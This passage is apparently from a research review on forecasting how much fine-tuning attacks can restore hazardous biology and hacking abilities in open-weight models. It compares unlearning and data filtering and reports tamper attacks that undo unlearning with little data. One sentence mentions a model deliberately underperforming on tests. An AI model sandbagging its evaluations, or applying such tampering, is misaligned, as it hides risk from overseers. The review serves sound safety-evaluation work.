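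Leaked benchmark questions can do more harm. Suppose a model of capability 1 appears to have capability 2 because it was trained on the questions. In the worked example, the evaluator would forecast 70% when an attack would reach only 50%, which is a cautious error. But if that model was one of the two used to fit the curve, the curve would give 50% at capability 2, and the forecast for a model that really has capability 2 would be 20 percentage points too low. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for leaks. Evaluators can reduce the problem with new or private benchmarks, but they then have to run them on every model in the fit.

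Models with filtered training data could also deviate from the curve, because their general scores may not reflect how little they know about a subject the developer removed. The gpt-oss models seem to have stayed close to the trend despite their reduced biology data, but a more thorough filter might remove more of it. Adding domain loss or the model's own WMDP score to the fit could reveal missing knowledge, but not how easily an attacker could restore it.

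### Beyond the strongest attacked model

Extrapolation is riskiest for the most capable new models, where attack results are scarcest and an underestimate could do the most harm. The successful predictions for Llama 3.1 405B are encouraging, but they were of ordinary benchmark scores, not attack results. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that their curves stay stable doesn't apply to extrapolation, because they tested only models within the range of compute used for fitting.

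The capability score may not distinguish between the strongest models. If they get nearly everything right on the underlying benchmarks, their scores will be close even when their abilities differ. The leaderboard that Kearns used closed in March 2025, and its maintainers called it obsolete. An evaluator now needs harder tests and has to run them on the older models too. Elo ratings have no maximum, but they depend on which other models people are voting on.

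Choosing the right models to attack can reduce the error considerably. Suppose the errors in the attack results are independent and equally large on the log-odds scale. A line fitted to models at capabilities 0 and 1 then has three times as much error at capability 2 as one fitted to models at 0 and 3. One expensive attack on a strong model may therefore improve the forecast more than several cheap attacks on weak ones, provided a model stronger than the new one is available to attack.

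## Models with filtered or unlearned knowledge

Developers can reduce a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject through data filtering, which leaves hazardous text out of pre-training, or unlearning, which is additional training that tries to remove knowledge the model has already absorbed. Both can lower WMDP scores towards the 25% expected from guessing, but the resulting models may differ greatly in how capable they could become after fine-tuning. If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, an attacker only has to undo the suppression, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge. A model that deliberately underperformed on tests would cause the same problem as an unlearned one, because its low score would hide knowledge that fine-tuning could bring out.

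### Sixty-five unlearned models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make it forget material from biology papers. Among them, gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well. RMU disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text, while circuit breaking pushes those activations in directions unrelated to the original ones. Tamper attack resistance trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. The team saved eight checkpoints per method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

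They tried 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, for example by adding a string of tokens found by automated search. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, one pruned its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either fully or with low-rank adapters.

To choose the best checkpoint for each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score,

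U = [(W₀ − W) − (G₀ − G)] / (W₀ − 0.25),

where W is accuracy on WMDP biology, G is a weighted average of three general tests, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A score of 1 means that WMDP accuracy fell to guessing and nothing else got worse. Circuit breaking cut W from 0.70 to 0.26 and G by only 0.01, so U = 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy in percent for these checkpoints. The last column is the score on MT-Bench, which tests written conversation, before any attack.

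| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Strongest tampering | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
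| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Seven of the eight models recovered to between 57% and 71%. The tamper attack resistance model did not, but it could barely write fluently, so few people would want to use it.

The attacks needed very little data. In one of them, the team made a single update using 64 excerpts from biology papers that the WMDP developers had classed as non-hazardous. With at most 512 tokens per excerpt, that is no more than about 33,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text can't have taught the models dual-use virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. (Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps.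 This doesn't affect the single-step result.)

The scores before the attack would have been a very poor forecast, putting only 6 of 26 pairs of unlearned models in the right order, leaving out ties. This isn't good evidence that the order reliably reverses, because the scores were all close to guessing and the differences between them were probably mostly noise. The scores under the best prompt attack put 11 of 27 pairs in the right order, which is also no better than guessing.

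The original model's score was a much better forecast than the unlearned models' own scores. Predicting that every unlearned model would return to the original 70% gives a root-mean-square error of about 13 points, or 6.5 if tamper attack resistance is excluded. Using each unlearned model's score before the attack gives an error of about 35 points. A developer always has the original model's score, but outsiders may not.

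### Did cheaper attacks track fine-tuning?

Che and colleagues tabulated the gain in WMDP accuracy for each of the 65 models under each of the 11 attacks. They then ran a principal component analysis, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so a model's results under a few attacks are quite informative about its results under others. But the first component separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

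Gains from different prompt attacks correlated at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations between tampering attacks, and between tampering and prompt attacks, varied more and were generally weaker. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved much like prompt attacks that don't use the model's gradients. Results varied a lot even among adversarial fine-tuning attacks, so the results of one fine-tuning recipe may not reliably predict those of another.

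The team mainly wanted to predict the results of prompt attacks from those of tampering attacks, whereas forecasting the fine-tuned ceiling requires the reverse. Tampering worked well for the team's purpose. The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 60. An evaluator who knows only how a model responds to prompts should therefore expect fine-tuning to bring out at least as much, but can't say how much more.

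Prompt attacks didn't save compute either. The automated searches for adversarial prompts took between 630 and 25,600 forward passes through the model, while each fine-tuning attack took at most a few dozen updates. Gains on WMDP only weakly predicted results on a separate AISI biology test. Because all 65 models came from the same 8-billion-weight original, the study can't show whether any attack would correctly rank models from different developers.

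### Filtering before the model learns

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to a controlled test of filtering. It trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filter. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them. The list flagged 98% of the relevant papers in a test set, but it also flagged a great many harmless documents. Building and running the filters took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

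Measuring what the models had learned was difficult because some test questions can be answered by guessing from the options. On WMDP biology, always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they saw only the options, so the researchers also reported scores without those questions. In another version of the test, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The table gives accuracy in percent, along with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

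| Model | All WMDP biology | Without guessable questions | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full test, but most of the hazardous biology knowledge this suggests was probably skill at multiple-choice tests. When the answers were scored separately, the model got 24.4%, which is no better than guessing.

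The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank adapters. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as EleutherAI's comparison models, which relied on post-training safeguards. The attack used over 9,000 times as much text as the single update that undid most of Che and colleagues' unlearning.

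EleutherAI also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which allows a direct comparison with filtering. Before fine-tuning, the circuit-broken model looked safer than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, with either 0 or 16 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning reversed the order. Training on Wikipedia text alone, with no hazardous biology, quickly restored the circuit-broken model's score but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Ranking the models by either score before fine-tuning would therefore have wrongly predicted that the circuit-broken model would be safer afterward.

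It is hard to say how far this resistance extends. EleutherAI acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. It expects data to be the bigger obstacle, and notes that WMDP and its training papers cost over $200,000 to produce. The models were also weak for their size, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. A much more capable model might infer missing facts from the biology left in its training data, or learn them faster when fine-tuned on an attacker's papers.

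Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably remove whole areas of science but not niche topics. They cite Evo 2 as a case where removing a niche topic was not durable. They also cite the filtering of gpt-oss as ineffective, and suggest that results depend on how a developer implements the filter. Filtering also seems to do little to reduce a model's tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests, perhaps because neither depends on precise facts.

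Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone gives them. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit-broken models struggled even though the abstract contained the answer, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. A forecast for a filtered model must therefore state whether the attacker can give it documents or a search tool, because this could determine whether the model's ceiling is low or high.

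### A test for hidden knowledge

If a model's accuracy rises after fine-tuning on hazardous papers, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned new facts from the papers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell which happened. They collected facts where knowing some doesn't help with guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The retraining can't have taught the model the answers to the test questions, so a large gain in accuracy on them means that it still had the knowledge.

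Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. One set of facts came from WMDP, with overlapping questions removed.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because random guessing still scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6% after the attack. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 36.6/45, or 81% of the original performance above guessing, so most of the knowledge would still not have been removed.

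As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on the birthdays of some invented people and tested it on the birthdays of others, which it had never seen. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, six points above guessing. Luck could easily account for that gap, because there were only 157 questions and the best result was chosen from many combinations of settings.

In a harder version of the test, they taught a model invented birthdays and then trained it to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%, so retraining worked even when the model had to hide very specific facts.

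But a failure to recover the knowledge doesn't prove that it is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts wouldn't uncover the others. The test also needs independent facts, and Deeb and Roger say that it can't easily cover a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. It is therefore a reasonable test for WMDP biology but a poor one for hacking.

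EleutherAI also trained its unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that its word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on a version of WMDP biology that leaves out guessable questions. The gap between them stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score. Together with the lack of any gain from Wikipedia text, this is good evidence that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

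Higher scores after fine-tuning can also be misleading. In another experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, and the models' scores on its hazard tests often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. An evaluator who sees a small rise in scores should test the model on questions whose answers are hard to guess before concluding that it has regained any knowledge.

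### What each signal can detect

Retraining changes the weights, so it isn't a measurement of the unmodified model. The signals that leave the weights alone are less conclusive.

A low probe score doesn't show whether knowledge is absent or only suppressed. RMU and circuit breaking both alter the activations that a probe reads, and Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models even when prompts can still bring out the knowledge. Jang and colleagues' probes failed in the same way. A high probe score is more useful. If a probe does well while the model's own answers are no better than guessing, the activations must carry relevant information, as seems to have happened with Evo 2. The evaluator still needs to control for what the probe learned from its labels.

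Domain loss has a similar weakness, although this is inferred, not tested. A filtered model should predict virology papers badly because it hasn't read any, and a model unlearned with gradient difference will also predict them badly because it was trained to. A model that knows no virology can still predict grammar, common words and the layout of a paper, so a model that does much worse than that, and only on virology, has probably been trained to do so. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the model with a filtered model of similar general ability. Erasure of language memory would be harder to detect because it trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject.

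Evidence is mixed on whether examples in the prompt can bring back unlearned knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that five solved examples, or simply rewording the questions, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, which would be far worse than guessing on a four-option test, so part of the gain may have come from the model giving valid answers again. Che and colleagues also tried prompts with many examples, and these consistently failed to bring back the unlearned knowledge. A big gain from examples about other facts is therefore a warning sign, but an evaluator can't be much reassured if accuracy stays flat as examples are added.

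Putting a source text in the prompt may be a better diagnostic. A model that knows little about a subject should still be able to read an abstract and answer a question about it. If a model can do this for harmless subjects but not for hazardous biology, something is interfering with its use of the text. In EleutherAI's tests, filtered models did well and circuit-broken models did badly, which fits this pattern. However, the test detects only the interference, not whether the model has the underlying knowledge. When EleutherAI applied circuit breaking to filtered models, they also failed with the abstract, even though they had little knowledge to suppress.

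Fits from general benchmarks can't distinguish filtering from unlearning either, because neither changes general ability much. Six of the eight unlearned models in the table kept MMLU scores of 59% to 63%, compared with 64% for the original, and EleutherAI's filtered models lost less than two points. Nobody ran such a fit in these studies, but it would presumably predict about the same WMDP score for a model before and after either intervention. That prediction would be roughly right for most unlearned models once an attacker had fine-tuned them, but too high for EleutherAI's filtered models at the attack budgets tested.

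A WMDP score well below the curve is therefore a reason to ask the developer whether it used unlearning or filtered the training data. If it used unlearning, the sensible forecast is the score before unlearning, or the curve's value if that score isn't available. If it filtered the data, the evaluator needs to know how broadly it filtered and at which stage of training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The stage at which material is removed matters in the most prominent recent case, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) places it in the three-trillion-parameter class. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's disclosure that the model got steadily better at exploiting software vulnerabilities as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this to security tasks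 in reinforcement learning and to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. For the public release, it removed that material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The new model appears to share its base with the earlier Kimi K3, so the original pre-training data was probably unchanged.

Moonshot compared the released model with a checkpoint trained without the data removal, using an internal test on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. The unreleased checkpoint solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 33% for Kimi K3. If the three figures are comparable, removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

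Extra attempts might make up the difference without any fine-tuning. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 54% for the unreleased checkpoint and 42% for the released model. Five attempts with the released model would then solve more tasks than three with the unreleased checkpoint. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model would probably still fail some of them even with extra attempts.

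AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released Kimi model matched Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model tries to break into). Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest range. AISI tested it without malicious fine-tuning, so the results are a lower bound on the most it could do after fine-tuning.

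Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points. A well-resourced attacker could probably restore them, since Moonshot's own checkpoint reached 90.5% with the security material included. A smaller budget might not be enough. gpt-oss barely improved when OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking challenges. But Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its general coding training, which could help because much of hacking is coding. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are as closely tied to useful ones as offensive security is to defensive security. Moonshot is in the best position to test whether fine-tuning closes the gap, as it could give both checkpoints the same further training on security tasks and compare the results.

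## Short fine-tuning runs and the decision to run a full test

An evaluator who can't run a full test can instead fine-tune the model on a fraction of the attack data and extrapolate to the full dataset. A measurement of the unmodified model is worth using only if it predicts the full test's result better than this short run does, or nearly as well with much less compute.

Measurements of the unmodified model are hard to justify over short fine-tuning runs, because short runs already take little compute. Feng and colleagues' attacks on small models took less than two GPU-hours each, while some measurements, such as pass@k with hundreds of attempts, take a lot of compute. A short run can also expose suppressed knowledge that most measurements don't detect, as Che and colleagues' single-update attack did.

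### Extrapolating from a little data

*When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) reports that a model's loss after fine-tuning on D examples closely follows

L(D) = A / D^β + E,

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A and β are constants fitted to each model and task. The paper also fits a joint formula in which the effects of model size and data multiply.

This formula fails when there is little data. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion weights on translation, summarisation and instruction following, using between 200 and about 1.6 million examples. The loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and only then settled into the expected pattern. They call the slow stretch the pre-power phase. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases. Lin and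 colleagues' formula is

L(D) = B / (D₀ + D^β) + E,

where D₀ represents how much of the task the model had already learned in pre-training. While D^β is small compared with D₀, extra examples hardly change the loss. On a log scale, the typical error of the fit was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an older formula with the same number of constants.

The table applies the formula to two invented models, both with β = 0.5. Model V has B = 200, D₀ = 100 and E = 1.0, and Model Z has B = 24, D₀ = 20 and E = 1.6.

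| Examples | Loss of Model V | Loss of Model Z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| 1,600 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.18 | 1.62 |

Model Z leads until about 31,000 examples. An evaluator who stopped at 1,600 and drew a straight line through the three points on logarithmic axes would forecast a loss of 1.73 for V and 1.31 for Z at a million examples. This forecast ranks the models in the wrong order and makes the more dangerous kind of error, greatly underestimating how strong V would become.

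Lin and colleagues designed their forecasting method to avoid this problem. It fine-tunes a model on the largest subset of the data that the evaluator has enough compute for, then keeps halving the subset and fine-tuning again. It stops when a new result falls too far from a straight line through the earlier ones, which suggests that it has reached the pre-power phase. It then extrapolates from the results it has accepted. Because each run is half the size of the last, the whole series takes at most twice as much compute as the first run. The table shows how well several forecasts correlated with the models' results after fine-tuning on all the data.

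| Forecast | Share of data used | Instructions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1/8 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Result of the small run alone | 1/8 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Extrapolation | 1/512 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Result of the small run alone | 1/512 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Performance before fine-tuning | None | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Number of weights | None | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

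Performance before fine-tuning was nearly useless or worse for predicting performance after full fine-tuning, but even a tiny run was somewhat informative. Extrapolation helped most when data was scarce. With an eighth of the data, it mattered less for choosing the single best model. On a scale where the worst model scores 0% and the best 100%, the model that did best in the small run averaged 93%, compared with 98% for the one chosen by extrapolation.

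The weak results for number of weights may partly be an artefact of how the models split text into tokens. Lin and colleagues measured loss per token, which isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers, and their 30 models included several unrelated families. The GPT-2 tokenizer, for example, splits most Chinese characters into several tokens, and the translation task was from English to Chinese. Lin and colleagues also used harmless tasks and forecast loss rather than scores.

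Hazardous data is usually scarcer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, and EleutherAI's attack used 24,453 papers. Attacks this small could end before the model leaves the pre-power phase, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs worse when all its results come from that phase.

An attacker with little data would probably train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of search models, points out that formulas which assume a model sees each example once can't predict when repetition leads to overfitting. Repetition can also inflate an intermediate score. Kang and colleagues found that scores after supervised fine-tuning were often biased towards simple or repeated data, and so were misleading about how well the model would do after reinforcement learning.

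### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of mathematics problems a model solves as training goes on:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score, A is the score at which the curve flattens out, and B sets the curve's steepness. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain. With invented values of R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the score is 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

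A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely matched its results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 stayed accurate up to 45,000. Predicting the results this way saves only half to two-thirds of the compute. Most of the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the curve less stable. That excluded portion uses hundreds of times as much compute as Feng and colleagues' entire attacks on models of similar size, so it isn't clear that the method would work for a brief test.

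Here too, some training methods that looked better at small budgets ended up worse. Khatri and colleagues also raised the fitted value of A from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. A curve therefore forecasts the result of one recipe, and a better recipe's curve can flatten out at a higher level.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing power, while those for coding and planning were more variable. The researchers also trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. An evaluator who wants to avoid handling hazardous data therefore can't assume that a short run on harmless problems will show the effects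 of training on hazardous ones.

### When the score is still at chance

Extrapolation has nothing to work with if a model scores zero both before and after a small run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get stronger. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models on four harmless benchmarks. Fine-tuned models started to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, meaning at a weaker stage, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point further towards weak models. They describe this with two formulas:

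score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (ln D)^α + C.

L is the model's pre-training loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss below which the model starts to do better than chance. The other letters are fitted constants.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model, then lowered D to the few examples in a prompt to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. An evaluator could instead use the same curve to estimate how much data an attacker would need, given a model's loss. For example, if k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.8, a model with a loss of 2.3 would start to improve when ln D reaches 5, or about 150 examples. Nobody seems to have tested this use on hazardous tasks, and comparing models from different developers would require measuring their loss on the same text.

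The original forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point on all four benchmarks. The method worked across a roughly fourfold increase in computing power on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about a twofold increase on the other two. The significance of a 0.1-nat error depends on the models. In a separate forecast for a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 would need to improve by another 0.15 nats, which they equated with growing from 70 billion to about 325 billion weights. At that scale, being off by 0.1 nats would mean a large error in model size. They couldn't check the forecast because no such model existed.

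van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) solve the same problem without fine-tuning in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model the first 30% of a worked solution, then 40%, and so on. Weak models that score nearly zero on the real test then score above zero on the easier versions. A single curve fitted to hint level and model size predicts how larger models will do with no hints at all. Across several model families and three harmless benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

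These are forecasts for larger models as released, not for the same model after an attack. But hints could make a short fine-tuning attack more informative. If a model fails every capture-the-flag exercise before and after the attack, an evaluator could replay part of a successful attempt and check whether the attack improved the model's chances of finishing. Hints also reduce the number of attempts needed. When van Adrichem and colleagues ranked models with nearly equal scores, one hinted attempt per problem worked about as well as five or six ordinary ones. They estimate that a single attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so the saving could be considerable.

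Chance limits the accuracy of all such forecasts. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the point in training at which a model acquires an ability depends heavily on the random seed. Two models with the same design and data can therefore have different abilities.

### Giving every model the same practice

Some models had seemed better than others largely because their developers had already trained them on tasks similar to the test, which partly explains why performance appears to jump suddenly. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, most of the sudden jumps disappeared.

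Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this approach to 61 models and 24 harmless benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 training examples with low-rank adapters, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a validation set. That produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2.

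| Rankings compared | Average τ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, models as released | 0.52 | 76% |
| Two benchmarks, after practice on each | 0.76 | 88% |
| Text prediction before practice and benchmark score after it, base models | 0.78 | 89% |
| The same, post-trained models | 0.51 | about 76% |

Fine-tuning improved the agreement between model rankings for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It also raised the share of variation in scores explained by a single principal component from 70% to 86%. This suggests that models differ less in their particular strengths than their ordinary scores imply, and that one fine-tuning run on a convenient task might predict fairly well how models would rank on a hazardous task.

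The third row also suggests that loss is a useful signal, at least for base models. Zeng and colleagues found that perplexity did worse than guessing, which seems to contradict this, but they compared 50 variants of one model, all the same size. Zhang and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and many pairs of them would be easy to rank by size alone. The fourth row supports the advice to measure loss on base models where possible.

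Fine-tuning on a harmless task would not reveal a gap in hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models had nearly the same general ability, so they would probably rank close together after fine-tuning on almost any subject except the one the filter removed. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. Fine-tuning might behave similarly on a hazard test.

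Practice requires training data, and for many hazardous subjects evaluators have none they can share. Wang and Heckel (2026) avoid this problem in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Their method first applies reinforcement learning to a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. Training then continues on the test questions without using their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority.

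On two mathematics tests, this raised the rank correlation between the models' results from 0.58 to 0.91. With a very small Qwen model, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for supervised practice. Its results were also more consistent. One model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points with the choice of public dataset for supervised practice, but by less than one point with the choice of single example.

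The method raised scores substantially on a test of medical diagnosis, the closest of these tasks to a hazardous subject. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and a medical version of Gemma with 4 billion weights rose from 69.4% to 86%. These gains can't have come from new medical text, so the method looks useful for estimating how much an attacker could gain from elicitation alone. It provides little information about how much an attacker with specialist material could gain.

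Majority voting can teach a model to give the same answer to almost every question. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of cases. A model that refuses most hazardous questions might likewise learn to refuse all of them, so evaluators would have to remove refusals first. The method also doesn't suit programming, where two correct answers can look quite different, so it probably won't work for most hacking tasks.

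### Checking a combined forecast

An evaluator could combine several signals and the results of a short fine-tuning run into one forecast, much as Zeng and colleagues' classifier combined five signals. To test whether the forecast is reliable, the evaluator first has to attack a varied set of models at the full budget. The set should include base and post-trained models of many sizes from competing developers, along with some models trained on filtered data and some that have undergone unlearning.

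It also needs models that stay harmless after fine-tuning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which covers abilities that appear during pre-training, recommends building a library of training runs in which researchers deliberately blocked the ability. Without such cases, researchers cannot measure how often forecasts raise false alarms. Models trained on thoroughly filtered data could serve this purpose for fine-tuning forecasts.

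The evaluator then leaves out one family at a time, fits the forecast to the rest, and predicts the results for the missing family. Before seeing those results, the evaluator should write down the signals, the formula, the attack budget and the danger threshold. Ideally, a separate team runs the attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. People who check their own forecasts may be similarly optimistic.

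A forecast should include an interval. If 90% intervals are accurate and the errors are independent, there is about a 96% chance that they will contain the true result for at least 16 of 20 held-out models, so 12 out of 20 would be a clear failure. Passing this test once does not guarantee that later forecasts will be reliable. The forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* passed three blind tests, but the paper warns that a fixed calibration fails when a new training recipe changes how quickly abilities appear. New attack methods could also make it fail.

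*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that small runs can predict large ones if researchers tune them rigorously and extrapolate cautiously. Van Adrichem and colleagues had an average error of 10.2 points with one training run at each of the original model sizes. The error fell to 3.3 points after they added repeat runs and two more sizes.

Finally, the forecast has to be more accurate than simple predictions based on the number of weights, a general capability score, or the short run alone, all tested on the same held-out families. A combined forecast with a pairwise accuracy of 85% adds little if the number of weights alone gives 83%.

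No published study appears to have done all this for hazardous tasks. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack only removed refusals, Hossain and colleagues measured willingness to comply, and neither team tested a forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues say that they haven't tried their method on safety evaluations and that doing so would be worthwhile.

### Screening 100 models

Even an imperfect forecast could save a lot of testing. Suppose 10 out of 100 models would cross a danger threshold after fine-tuning, and a signal flags 90% of these and 20% of the other 90.

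| | Would cross the threshold | Would stay below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a full test | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Cleared without one | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The evaluator runs 27 full tests instead of 100 and misses one of the ten dangerous models. Choosing 27 models at random would miss about seven on average. But if general capability alone caught eight of the ten with the same number of false alarms, the signal would add only one more.

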